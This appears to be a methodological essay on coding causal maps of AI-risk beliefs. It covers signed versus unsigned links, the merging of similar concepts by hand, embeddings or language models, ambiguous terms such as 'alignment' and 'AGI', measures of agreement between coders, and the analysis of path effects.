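Their main example is a pair of diary entries. In one, the writer was eating less and felt lethargic. In the other, the writer had started to eat adequately and felt livelier. Signed coding would give both entries the same link, a plus from "amount eaten" to "energy", and so lose the difference between a bad time and a recovery. It would also imply that the writer believes more food generally means more energy. The writer never stated this rule and might reject it, since a large dinner can make people sluggish. The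 minimalist scheme gives each entry its own link, such as "started to eat adequately" to "feeling more lively" for the second.

Signs cause the most trouble when a speaker thinks both too much and too little of something are harmful. Powell and colleagues ask how a coder should treat one person who got tired because it was hot and another who got tired because it was cold. An AI expert might similarly say that weak regulation causes accidents, and that very strict regulation also causes them, by driving developers underground. A coder who uses the single concept "strictness of regulation" has to draw both a minus and a plus to "accidents", which makes the expert seem to contradict themselves. The minimalist coder can record "weak regulation" and "very strict regulation" as two causes of accidents, as the expert did.

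However, leaving out signs removes more information from the two speakers' maps. Speaker A says that competition shortens testing and that licensing would slow competition. The minimalist links run from "competition between labs" to "shorter testing" and from "licensing" to "slower competition". The scheme doesn't mark slower competition as the opposite of competition, so the map can't show that licensing would give labs more time to test. Powell and colleagues offer an optional way of marking labels as opposites, which restores some of the information the signs carried. The scheme can't record Speaker B's last claim at all, because a link can only mean "X influenced Y" and the claim is that licensing has no influence.

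The scheme could also hide a crux, such as whether slower releases lead to fewer or more accidents. If a researcher later groups both effects under "accidents", two officials who disagree only on that point will have identical links.

Powell and colleagues say it is fairly easy to agree on how to apply minimalist coding to about 90% of the explicit causal claims in a text without losing essential information. They base the figure on long experience, give no count, and call it a working hypothesis. Most of that experience comes from interviews and reports about international development, in which people usually describe things that have already happened. A minimalist link normally implies that both the cause and the effect occurred. That doesn't fit what Speaker A says about a catastrophe that has not happened and a licensing law that does not exist. The share of claims that fit may therefore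 be lower in texts on AI risk.

The group also has a commercial interest in the question, because it works through Causal Map Ltd, which sells mapping software built around this kind of coding. The business benefits from a scheme simple enough for software to apply to thousands of documents. This doesn't make the arguments wrong, and the diary example is a fair criticism of signed maps, but someone outside the group should check the 90% figure.

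Maps of AI-risk beliefs need plus and minus signs on their links, because people argue mainly about whether a policy would make things better or worse. Coders can still follow the minimalists by keeping the quotation attached to every link, so that readers can see what the speaker said before coding, and by leaving the sign open when the text doesn't supply one. Powell and colleagues note that a signed version of their scheme would need an "unknown" value alongside plus and minus, much like Deegan's "not clear".

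### What an arrow leaves out

None of these schemes records how likely the speaker thinks something is. If one speaker thinks undetected misalignment has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe and another thinks the chance is 90%, both get a plus at A3. They may disagree completely about what governments should do, and their maps would not show why.

The map also leaves out timing. Someone may think that licensing would increase accidents for two years, while companies adjust, and reduce them after that. The coder has to draw both a plus and a minus from licensing to accidents, which makes this sequence look like a conflict. Many arguments about AI turn on which of two things will happen first, such as whether researchers will learn to control powerful systems before companies build them. Arrows can show that both developments affect the risk, but not that their order matters. Deegan mentions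 that a text may also contain information about delays and about effects that are not proportional to their causes. The coding table in that procedure has no column for either, so a coder who wants to record them needs to add one.

Conditions are harder to preserve in a map. Suppose someone says that licensing would prevent a catastrophe only if other countries adopted it too. If the coder draws separate arrows from licensing and adoption abroad, the map makes it look as if either would help alone. If the coder instead combines them into one concept, the map no longer shows what the speaker thinks of licensing at home. When causes work together, as oxygen and a spark do to start a fire, Powell and colleagues optionally keep the links separate but give them a shared code, marked "AND".

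Powell and colleagues are less confident about causes that only help another cause to work. In their example, someone enjoys a holiday in Spain more because they remembered a phrase book. The phrase book did not cause the enjoyment the way the holiday did, so a more faithful map would have an arrow from the phrase book to the middle of the arrow between holiday and enjoyment. Powell and colleagues consider such cases rare, so they mostly leave out these arrows and explain the cases in the written analysis. Such cases may be more common in AI policy, where people often support a measure such as outside audits because it would make another measure, such as licensing, work.

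The word "unless" causes the same difficulty, and it can lead a coder to reverse the speaker's position. Take the claim "advanced AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers solve alignment". Solving alignment means finding out how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A coder would probably draw a plus arrow from "advanced AI" to "catastrophe" and a minus arrow from "solving alignment" to "catastrophe". On this map, advanced AI is harmful and alignment research only offsets some of the harm. But the speaker may believe that advanced AI would be safe once researchers had solved alignment, and may be eager to build it then. A signed arrow can't express this, because its sign doesn't depend on anything else in the map.

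The coder can keep the condition by including it in the concept. A positive link from "advanced AI without solved alignment" to "catastrophe" is close to what the speaker said. But few other speakers will use that exact concept, so the more faithfully a coder records conditions this way, the harder it is to compare different people's maps.

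## Merging differently worded concepts

A researcher can compare two maps only where they share concepts. If one official talks about "licensing" and another about "permits for AI developers", a program that compares their maps will treat these as unrelated concepts until someone gives them the same label. Political scientists call this relabelling standardisation.

Wrongly merging two concepts can do more damage than misreading a sentence during coding, because it changes every link that touches either concept, while a misreading usually gets only one link wrong. In the table of claims by Speaker A and Speaker B, "competition between labs" and "rivalry between states" together touch five of the ten links. Laukkanen calls merging "sometimes even critical" to a study's findings. Merging usually causes no trouble when the labels stay close to people's own words, but it is harder to trust when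 the researcher translates those words into general theoretical terms.

### How general a label should be

According to van Esch and Joosen, no rule fixes how general the labels should be. They ask only that the labels accurately reflect what speakers mean and suit the research question. These two aims often conflict, because narrower labels preserve more of the speakers' meaning but leave the maps with less in common.

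One of their own examples shows how much the level can matter. They report a study that sorted the concepts in French president Nicolas Sarkozy's maps into two schools of economic thought. Keynesians favour government spending to support the economy, and ordoliberals favour strict rules and sound budgets. Before the euro crisis, Sarkozy's Keynesian ideas had 2.8 times the weight of the ordoliberal ones. After it began, the ordoliberal ideas dominated overall, but when van Esch separated ideas about budgets from ideas about money, only those about budgets had shifted from Keynesian to ordoliberal.

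Broad labels can also create a disagreement that no speaker expressed. Speaker A describes competition between labs, and Speaker B describes rivalry between states. People in AI policy might call either one "racing", so a researcher could give both that label. The map would then show A claiming that licensing slows racing and B claiming that it does not, when A could be right about labs and B about states. The merge also makes racing the best-connected concept in the pooled map, which an analyst could mistake for a sign of its importance.

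Labels that are too narrow cause the opposite error. Suppose a third speaker says a permit scheme would make AI companies race harder, because each would want to be the first to qualify. If the researcher keeps "permit scheme" separate from "licensing", and "race between AI companies" separate from "competition between labs", the third speaker's map shares no concepts with Speaker A's. The two speakers seem to be discussing different subjects, although they disagree about whether licensing slows competition between labs or speeds it up. The crux appears only after the researcher merges both pairs of labels.

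One way to check a merge is to put the shared label back into each speaker's sentence and ask whether the speaker would still accept it. The third speaker would probably accept "licensing intensifies competition between labs". Speaker B might well reject "licensing does nothing about racing", since B never denied that licensing could slow a race between companies.

Researchers can also keep both a broad and a narrow concept by using two-part labels, such as "racing; between labs" and "racing; between states". Powell's group suggests such labels, for example "Monetary policy; interest rate cuts", in Causal Map's *The Architect and the Clerk* (2026), an analysis of central bank speeches. If two speakers disagree at the broad level but not at the narrow one, merging the concepts probably created the disagreement.

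### Fixed lists, synonym lists and language models

A researcher who can question people directly can avoid merging by giving everyone the same list of concepts. Laukkanen describes lists of about 50 concepts, from which each respondent picks around ten. The list may leave out what matters to the respondents.

*Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* (2021) tested a fixed list of concepts with 30 Tanzanian fishers. The fishers first explained in interviews why the stock of Nile perch was changing, then built maps on a screen from a set of pictures. The two methods produced broadly similar concepts and links, although the picture-based maps were more complex. This supports using a fixed list, but the researchers had drawn on earlier interviews to choose the pictures. A list for AI risk would need similar groundwork in every camp, or it would impose one camp's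 concepts on the others.

The wording of a document is already fixed, so the researcher needs a synonym list that assigns each original phrase to a standard label. Laukkanen recommends starting with broad provisional groups and dividing them after collecting all the phrases. The software keeps the original wording, so a second person can sort the phrases by label and spot a group that mixes companies with governments.

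Language models can do this sorting too, but the result depends on how cautious their instructions are. *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) maps the theory that a rising power and an established one tend to drift into war. Its language model removes duplicates, groups the remaining concepts by theme, and then merges those that are "different facets of the same underlying causal concept". A model with that instruction could reasonably merge lab competition and state rivalry as facets of racing.

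*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) uses a much stricter instruction, because the merging is meant only to correct inconsistent names within a diagram. The instruction includes the line "When in doubt, do not combine the variables", and the model may only very rarely merge names that differ by more than one character. That would prevent the racing mistake, but it would also keep "licensing" and "permit scheme" separate.

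### Matching labels by their similarity

Large collections contain too many phrases for anyone to sort by hand. Software can turn each phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v, it equals (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The researcher sets a threshold, and the program merges phrases whose similarity exceeds it. A threshold that is too high leaves synonyms separate, while one that is too low merges concepts that the speakers meant to distinguish.

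Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, looked for a merging threshold for two large public collections of causal claims. They lowered the threshold gradually and counted self-loops, which are arrows from a concept to itself. If a source says that X causes Y, then X and Y are probably different things, so a merge that turns the arrow into a loop is probably a mistake. New loops began to form at about 0.95, where merging had removed 4.95% of the concepts and 1.43% of the links.

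This test would catch some mistakes in the two speakers' maps. If a program merged "rivalry between states" with "capability work", both of Speaker B's arrows between them would become loops. The test would miss the racing mistake, because neither speaker drew an arrow between competition among labs and rivalry among states.

Berenberg and Bagrow's method also merges phrases in chains. If "competition between labs" is close enough to "rivalry between companies", which is close enough to "rivalry between states", all three become one concept, even if the first and last are too far apart to merge directly. A stricter version would require every pair in the group to pass the threshold.

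Powell's group calls its own method magnetisation. For the study of central banks, a language model extracted 37,648 causal claims from 522 speeches, keeping the speakers' wording. Software grouped phrases with similar meanings, and a language model proposed a name, or "magnet", for each group, which the researchers could edit. The program then set the original groups aside and assigned each phrase to the magnet closest to it in meaning, or to none if the similarity was below 0.62. A higher threshold makes the phrases under each magnet more alike but leaves more phrases out. Similarity scores depend on the embedding model and on the phrases, so neither 0.62 nor 0.95 is a safe default for texts about AI.

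The overview map of the speeches used 18 magnets and showed only the 40 links that appeared in the most speeches. It covered 8% of the claims. Climate change came up too rarely to feature much among the main magnets, so the researchers made ten new ones for that subject. A claim about AI that few people make could disappear in the same way, even if it is central to a disagreement.

One of the new magnets was "Climate change and the need for action", and the map has an arrow from it to financial risks for banks and insurers. A reader cannot tell from the arrow whether speakers thought climate change endangers banks or action against it does. A magnet called "AI risk and the need for regulation" would similarly combine the danger with the disputed remedy. Causal Map acknowledges that the choice of magnets "shapes the entire model". Because the software keeps the original phrases, researchers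 can at least change the magnets or the threshold and check whether a finding still holds.

### Paths that nobody claimed

Merging concepts also connects the texts they come from. It can cause the stitching error, which joins one author's claim that A causes B to another author's claim that B causes C, as happened with the pig farmer and the wheat farmer.

Suppose one researcher writes that safety research makes AI models more useful, and another writes that more useful models lead to more misuse. The pooled map then contains a path from safety research to misuse. The first researcher may have meant usefulness to hospitals and the second usefulness to criminals, in which case the two concepts should not have been merged. Even if they meant the same thing, each may doubt the other's claim.

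The "racing" label causes a worse problem. In the pooled map, licensing slows racing and racing speeds up capability work, so licensing appears to slow capability work. Speaker A never mentioned capability work, and Speaker B said that licensing does nothing about the rivalry that drives it.

An analyst can read a path as one person's argument if that person stated every link in the same text and used the middle concept in the same sense throughout. Even then, it is safer to call the conclusion implied unless the person stated it. Johnson and Ahn found in *Causal networks or causal islands?* that people who accept that A causes B and B causes C do not always conclude that A causes C.

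Combining links from different texts by the same author takes more care, because the author may have changed their mind or written for a different audience. The analyst can look for a passage that states the whole path, or ask the author. A path that combines links from different authors is the analyst's own argument, unless the authors agreed on it, for example if one quoted the other's claim and built on it.

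Causal paths pooled across sources can easily look like shared beliefs. In its comparison of central bank speeches by decade, Causal Map presents the most common one- and two-step paths to economic growth as each decade's "causal narratives". The filters it lists do not require both steps of a two-step path to come from the same speech, so some of these narratives may combine claims by different bankers. Analysts can avoid this by counting a path only when one source supplies all its links.

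Merging differently worded concepts requires a record of where each link came from. Olazabal, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Reproducibility in Participatory Systems Modelling*, recommend keeping every step traceable when combining maps from separate interviews. In their study of urban heatwaves, they warn that interviewees may understand the elements of a map differently, and that analysts' biases can affect how they treat the data.

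### Alignment, control, safety and AGI

A program that compares only labels cannot separate two meanings of the same word, whatever its similarity threshold. If two speakers use "alignment" to mean different things, the program will merge the two concepts because their labels are identical.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three senses of "alignment". An AI system may count as aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users want, if its use does not create or worsen harmful social trends, or if it does not pursue goals that could lead it to take over. A recommender system that maximises clicks as its designers intended, but makes people addicted, is aligned in the first sense but not the second.

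Jha and colleagues' main example would produce a false disagreement on a causal map. Someone concerned with social harms may say that reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, improves alignment because it limits misinformation. Someone worried about a takeover may say that it works against alignment because it makes AI systems more competent and therefore more dangerous. If the map labels both effects "alignment", it shows a positive and a negative link between the same two concepts. With separate labels, each speaker could accept the other's link. They may still disagree about how plausible a takeover is, which Jha and colleagues consider a question of fact, and separate labels make that disagreement easier to see. Jha and colleagues argue from examples, though, and leave it to future experiments to measure how often fewer hallucinations come with a greater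 capacity for deception.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. They describe safety researchers as treating alignment as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as one of justice. However, they sorted papers into camps by keyword, and the 83.1% measures co-authorship rather than differences in meaning, though it gives a mapper good reason to expect such differences.

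"Control" is also ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that it can mean the general problem of steering AI systems or a specific set of guardrails for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) says that "safety" can mean preventing accidents or steering AI towards human values, and argues that the second meaning departs from the one engineers use for safety-critical systems.

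Asking speakers to define their terms helps only partly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that many researchers would agree AI safety covers any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, but often treat some of that research as marginal or as a different field. A coder should therefore also look at which research a speaker counts as safety work.

Definitions of AGI differ enough to change the sign of a link. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that this definition, unlike many others, does not explicitly emphasise generality. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The claim that AGI would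 threaten most jobs almost follows from OpenAI's definition, but not from the survey's. One speaker could therefore affirm this link and another deny it without disagreeing about any particular machine.

Something similar happened in 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in a language model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed on what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence.

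However, a shared definition does not remove every disagreement. The experts in the survey all had the same definition of AGI in front of them but still fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

To avoid false disagreements, coders can label these concepts by what the speaker means and keep the original word in the quotation. For "alignment", Jha and colleagues suggest asking what has to be aligned, and with what. This leads to labels such as "AI does what its developers intend" and "AI does not try to take over". If neither is clear from the text, the coder can write "alignment (sense unclear)" and leave the concept unmerged.

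## Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders who follow the same manual can still draw different maps of the same speech. To measure the difference, researchers have both code the text independently and then compare the results. Many researchers skip this step or don't report it. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) cites a review of 137 content-analysis articles, of which only 69% gave any information about agreement between coders.

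Coders can disagree about units, classification or merging. Speaker A, for example, said that licensing would push work to secretive developers, "who test less". Coders disagree about units, the pieces of text that need coding, if one finds two causal claims in this remark and another finds only one because the last three words look like a description. They disagree about classification if both find the second claim but give it different causes or signs. They disagree about merging if one later merges "secretive developers" with "careless companies" while the other keeps the two apart. A single agreement figure for the whole process can't show which of these disagreements occurred.

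### Correcting for chance

Coders who guess will sometimes agree. Scott's pi, a common measure of agreement on classification, corrects for this:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both coders put in the same category. Expected agreement is the share they would put in the same category by chance. To estimate it, the researcher averages the two coders' shares of items in each category, squares each average and adds up the squares. Pi is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

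Suppose two coders each mark the same 100 links as plus or minus and agree on 84. If each used 80 pluses and 20 minuses, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so pi is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. If each had used 50 pluses and 50 minuses, expected agreement would be 0.50, and the same 84 matches would give a pi of 0.68. The correction for chance matters for texts on AI risk because, if nearly every link in a set of essays is a plus leading towards catastrophe, coders can reach a high percentage agreement by marking every link as a plus.

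Two similar measures appear in the studies below. Cohen's kappa uses the same formula but calculates expected agreement from how often each coder uses each category, rather than from the coders' average. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of coders and can give partial credit for codings that nearly match.

### Gallhofer's cabinet documents

Gallhofer (1978), in *Coders' reliability in the study of decision making concepts*, tested coders on a task similar to causal mapping. The coders read Dutch cabinet documents from 1914 and 1916 about two decisions and marked passages that expressed concepts from decision theory, including the present situation, the actions open to each side, the possible outcomes, and how likely and desirable those outcomes were. They didn't draw arrows between the concepts, so the task was simpler than coding a causal map.

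Gallhofer trained three coders individually for two weeks to divide sentences into units and classify the units, and was the fourth coder. Each coder first worked alone on the documents about the first decision. The coders then split into two groups, and each group discussed its differences and agreed on a common coding. Two months later they repeated the procedure on the same documents. Finally, the two groups met and agreed on a joint result. They coded the documents about the second decision in the same way, but only once.

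| Documents | Units: one group against the other (median score) | Classification: one group against the other (pi) | Classification: each coder against the joint result (pi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77–0.82 |
| First decision, two months later | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Second decision | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87–0.91 |

The groups' pi of 0.84 on the first attempt is high. The 0.92 on recoding is less impressive, because the coders had already read and discussed the same documents. Gallhofer had assumed that they would forget within two months, but later concluded that memory probably explained why each group's second classification was so close to its first. The 0.86 on the second decision is a better guide to how the groups would do on a new text. It is barely higher than the initial 0.84 and is based on only 98 units.

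The individual coders seem to have improved more, from 0.77–0.82 on the first decision to 0.87–0.91 on the second. Gallhofer took this as a sign that they were learning, but some of the improvement may have come from learning what the others would accept. The scores are also inflated, because each coder is compared with a joint result that they helped to make. If two coders agree on 60 passages out of 100 and settle the other 40 by tossing a coin, each will match the joint result on about 80. With four coders, each has less influence, but their scores are still inflated, and the most persuasive coder will look the most accurate.

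Gallhofer didn't report how well the four individuals agreed with one another before any discussion. That figure is the most relevant one for a project that gives each document to one coder. It would probably be lower than the figures for groups, because the groups had already corrected some of their members' mistakes.

### Agreeing on units

All of Gallhofer's pi figures leave out disagreements about units. Coders can only agree or disagree about how to classify a passage if they have both marked it, so Gallhofer calculated pi from the units that both groups had bracketed identically. There were 356 such units at first and 489 when the groups recoded the same documents. The first pi of 0.84 therefore excludes many passages where the groups drew different boundaries.

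Gallhofer measured agreement on boundaries separately, and used one sentence to show how much the result depends on the measure. In it, the writer did not rule out a satisfactory answer, which could greatly strengthen the Dutch position in a future peace treaty. One coder divided the sentence into three main units: the possibility, the answer and the stronger position. The other combined the first two. The two coders also marked slightly different words as expressing how desirable the stronger position was.

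These two codings scored 0.416 on Gallhofer's measure and 0.85 on an existing measure, D′. Gallhofer's measure counts agreement only on units with exactly the same boundaries, while D′ is less strict. Both scores are correct, but someone who read "0.85" in one article and "0.42" in another might not realize that they could describe the same pair of codings.

How a coder divides a statement into claims can also change the causal map. Suppose an official says that licensing would slow competition and so give labs time to test. A coder who treats this as one claim draws a single arrow from licensing to testing, while a coder who treats it as two draws one arrow from licensing to competition and another from competition to testing. Only the second map can show a disagreement about whether licensing slows competition.

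Campbell and colleagues met the same difficulty when a professor and an undergraduate assistant coded interviews with people at policy research organisations. One tended to mark a single paragraph where the other also marked the two or three before it. They solved this by having the professor first bracket the passages for the assistant to code. This makes it possible to compare how the two coders classify the same text, but the second coder already knows which passages contain something to code. In causal mapping, finding the claims is much of the work, so coders should start from unmarked text in at least some of the documents.

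### Published figures for causal maps

In a 1979 review of Axelrod's *Structure of Decision*, Gallhofer wrote that the reported agreement between coders "proved to be satisfactory". The review gives no numbers, so we can't tell from it whether "satisfactory" meant agreement on units, on classification or on both.

Coutts (2015), in *Group Assessment of Interview Ready Model Reliability*, reports figures for agreement on causal links. Working alone, Coutts had coded politicians' statements to build a model of how Australia decides to send troops abroad. Ten operational researchers who had not worked on the project then attended a workshop to check the coding, and Coutts used the results of nine.

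In one exercise, Coutts showed participants 22 coded examples and asked how far they agreed with each, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 88% of cases. In the other exercise, Coutts supplied the passage and the effect, and participants chose the cause from a list of up to 35 concepts. Their kappa scores against Coutts's coding averaged 0.44, with a median of 0.37. With so many causes to choose from, few matches would have happened by chance, so a kappa of 0.44 means that the average participant chose the same cause as Coutts roughly half the time.

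The same people approved most of the analyst's coding when they could see it, but often chose something else when they could not. A reviewer given a finished map will probably accept many links that they would not have drawn themselves. A colleague's review of a map can catch blunders, but it can't replace a second, independent coding.

Coutts's participants made only one decision about each passage. *From Variance to Invariance* (Huang, Weinig and colleagues, 2026) compared whole maps. Four economics students read news articles about inflation, marked events using a list of 26 categories, and drew arrows to show which events raised or lowered which others. The students had first sorted 488 articles by whether they discussed the causes of inflation, and often disagreed even about that. Huang and colleagues kept the 104 articles that most of the students said discussed the causes, but all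 four had agreed on only 33 of them.

Huang and colleagues then calculated alpha under three rules. The lenient rule, which counted two maps as matching if they shared at least one link, gave an alpha of 0.678. The moderate rule, based on how many changes would turn one map into the other, gave 0.320. The strict rule, which counted only identical maps as matching, gave 0.127. These maps had fewer than three links on average, whereas the maps of euro-crisis speeches had about a hundred, so it is unrealistic to expect coders to produce identical maps of a long speech.

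Agreement was better when Huang and colleagues counted only the links that led directly to inflation, with alpha rising to 0.441 under the moderate rule and 0.202 under the strict one. The students agreed more about whether the direct causes raised or lowered inflation (0.483 under the strict rule) than about what those causes were (0.285). This is fairly encouraging for mapping beliefs about AI risk, where disputes often depend on whether one thing raises or lowers another, but coders still have to identify the same concepts before they can compare the direction of the links.

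Software highlighted possible events before the students began, which may have raised these figures. The students added only 41% of the events in the final maps themselves, so many of the rest started as suggestions that all four had seen. But the rules gave no credit for categories that were close in meaning, which would have lowered the figures.

None of these three studies measured agreement on merging. Gallhofer, Coutts, and Huang and colleagues all gave coders a ready-made list of categories, so the coders had no differently worded concepts to merge. Gallhofer also complains in a review that Axelrod's volume doesn't fully explain how to combine separate claims into one map. A researcher could report excellent agreement on coding, then merge the concepts without a second person and change half the links. A simple check would be to give two people the same list of phrases and count how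 many of the first person's merged pairs the second person also merged.

### How much training coders need

Van Esch and Joosen write that coders need "relatively little training" to reach good agreement if they have a detailed manual. They cite Axelrod's volume and other studies from the 1970s and 1990s but give no figures. The training in the studies above suggests the claim is too optimistic.

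Gallhofer's coders had two weeks of individual teaching followed by group discussions, and one of the four had designed the scheme. Coutts's participants had only brief training at the workshop, and most of them did much worse. The only two with a kappa above 0.60 were also the only two who had used content analysis before. These results fit the expectation that practice helps, but two people can't prove much, and Coutts's list of concepts was also much longer than Gallhofer's. Huang and colleagues tested their instructions on three students over two months and revised them after discussing each round, but the final four students still seldom drew the same map.

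Van Esch and Joosen also say that coders of documents need extensive knowledge of the topic and the speaker's background. Their claim about training may hold for people who already know the subject, but a project that has to teach its coders the subject needs to count that time as training too.

Popping's *Coding issues in cognitive mapping of games* shows why this knowledge matters. The coders read motions in the Dutch parliament and judged whether the proposer and the government saw the present situation and the proposed change as good or bad. One motion observed that a project had gone over budget and asked the government to negotiate a lower price. The observation looks neutral, but Popping codes it as negative because the request implies that the government should already have been negotiating. The government's view doesn't appear in the motion, so the coder has to find it in the debate.

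Coders of AI-risk texts face the same problem when a forum post skips steps in an argument that the forum's regular readers know. But coders' background knowledge can also mislead them, because two coders from the same research community may fill a gap with the same familiar argument and agree perfectly about something the author never meant.

### What discussion adds

Discussion between coders raises agreement. In Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, five people classified 21 papers on conservation, and the average agreement between the main coder and the others rose from 45% to 88% after discussion. In a study by Campbell and colleagues, agreement rose from 54% to 96%.

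Much of this improvement is real. Beher and colleagues found that most disagreements came from mistakes, such as a forgotten tick box, a wrong code number or an overlooked passage. A coder who sees the passage can correct the mistake without giving up an opinion. But their coders made no fewer mistakes in later rounds, so a few practice sessions may not remove the need for a second reader.

Some of the improvement may come from deference. When the professor and the assistant in Campbell's project settled a disagreement, the assistant gave way 69% of the time. Both thought this reflected the professor's greater knowledge, and pointed out that the professor gave way in the other cases and that 9% of their disagreements stayed unresolved. But Campbell and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure, and the 96% agreement figure alone doesn't show whether deference played a part.

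Pi, kappa and alpha all assume that coders decide independently, so researchers should calculate them from the codes assigned before any discussion and report the result even if the map uses the codes agreed on in discussion. Gallhofer's comparison between groups meets this assumption because members talked only within their own group.

Coders should leave some disagreements unresolved, even after discussion. For example, two careful coders might never agree on what "that" refers to when Speaker B says licensing "does nothing about that". Forcing them to choose one reading would raise the agreement figure but hide an ambiguity in the text. It would be better to keep both readings and check whether the choice between them affects the analysis.

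### Agreement without validity

Beher and colleagues point out that when coders make the same classification error, measured agreement rises but validity falls, and people become more confident in data that misrepresent the text.

Coders can agree closely because they all follow the same bad rule. If they all followed the euro-crisis manual in leaving out merely probable links, they could agree almost perfectly, but all their maps would lack Speaker A's link from undetected misalignment to catastrophe. Researchers can also raise agreement by combining categories that coders confuse. For example, using "racing" for both labs and states would raise agreement but blur the two speakers' claims.

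Agreement also doesn't establish what a feature of the map measures. Two coders could agree exactly on how complex a student's map is without knowing whether its complexity reflects knowledge of the subject or a general trait of the student's thinking. Nadkarni and Narayanan tested this separately with students in *Validity of the Structural Properties of Text-Based Causal Maps* and concluded that complexity reflected knowledge of the subject.

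### Similar links, different conclusions

Two coders can agree on most individual links and still produce maps that support different conclusions. If they agree on each link 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every link of a five-link path only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Disagreement over a single link can change the position a map attributes to a speaker. Speaker A's map has seven links, and licensing reaches the general interest by two paths. On one, licensing slows competition, which leaves more time for testing, so the path is positive. On the other, licensing pushes work to secretive developers, who test less, so the path is negative. The map therefore leaves the overall effect of licensing open. If a second coder agrees on six of the links but reads "who test less" as a description and draws no arrow for it, the negative path disappears, and the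 second coder's map shows Speaker A supporting licensing.

Even with a high agreement rate of six out of seven, the coders would disagree about whether Speaker A favours the policy. Researchers can detect such disagreements by running the same analysis on both coders' maps and counting how often the two maps give a policy the same total effect.

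## Analysing a finished map

Most analysis of a finished map starts from its paths, because their signs show whether the speaker's claims imply that a policy raises or lowers an outcome.

### Path signs and total effects

Speaker A's map has two paths from licensing to catastrophe:

licensing —(−)→ competition between labs —(−)→ safety testing —(−)→ undetected misalignment —(+)→ catastrophe

licensing —(+)→ work by secretive developers —(−)→ safety testing —(−)→ undetected misalignment —(+)→ catastrophe

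The upper path has three minus signs, so licensing lowers the chance of catastrophe along that path. The lower path has two, so licensing raises the chance along that one. The total effect is undetermined rather than 0, because Speaker A thinks licensing affects the chance in two opposite ways.

Tracing paths by hand through a map with a hundred links is impractical, so analysts use software. It stores the map as a table of numbers, the valency matrix, with a row and a column for each concept and +1, −1 or 0 in each cell. Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman (2012) explain in *Detecting and measuring crucial differences between cognitive maps* that multiplying this matrix by itself reveals the paths two links long, multiplying by it again reveals those three links long, and so on.

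This shortcut can go wrong on a map like Speaker A's. Licensing reaches safety testing by two paths of two links each. One contributes (−1) × (−1) = +1 and the other (+1) × (−1) = −1. They add up to 0, which is also what the cell would contain if there were no path. A program therefore has to count positive and negative paths separately. It also needs another way to store Speaker B's claim that licensing does nothing about the rivalry between states, because a 0 in the matrix already means that there is no arrow.

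### Choosing between policies

Axelrod's consistency rule, which favours options with a positive total effect on the utility concept, gives no verdict on licensing in Speaker A's map.

It also fails when several options qualify. Suppose Speaker A adds that government inspectors would lengthen safety testing, and so would public money for better testing methods. Each proposal then has a single path to the general interest, with two minus signs, so both qualify.

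George Nozicka, Matthew Bonham and Michael Shapiro broke such ties with a lexicographic rule in the appendix on simulation in Axelrod's book. The analyst ranks the speaker's goals, compares the options on the most important one, and moves to the next goal only if there is a tie. If Speaker A cares first about avoiding catastrophe and second about saving public money, company-funded inspectors would beat a public grant.

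The repair needs a ranking of goals, which speakers seldom give. If a coder has assigned every judgement of good or bad to one utility concept, there are no separate goals to rank. The rule also doesn't help with licensing, because licensing's effect on the top goal is undetermined. Treating this as a tie would mean deciding a policy about catastrophe by its cost.

### Adding strengths to the links

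Conflicting paths can be compared if people say how strong each influence is. Septer and colleagues asked employees to do this after two Dutch inspection agencies merged in 2006. The employees rated 22 possible links from −3 (a strong decrease) to +3 (a strong increase), and 94 of them were included in the analysis. For each path from the merger to a goal, such as productivity, the researchers calculated a partial effect:

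partial effect = product of the link strengths / 3^(number of links − 1)

The division keeps long paths on the same scale as short ones. The total effect on a goal is the average of the partial effects of all possible indirect paths to it. For one employee, six of the ten possible paths from the merger to productivity had a negative effect and the other four had none, and the average was −0.56. When asked directly about the merger's effect on productivity, the same employee answered −1.

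Other researchers combine strengths differently. According to Septer and colleagues, Kosko gave a path the strength of its weakest link, as did Montibeller and Belton (2006) in *Causal maps and the evaluation of decision options*. Montibeller and Belton also kept separate figures for the strongest positive path and the strongest negative path instead of averaging them.

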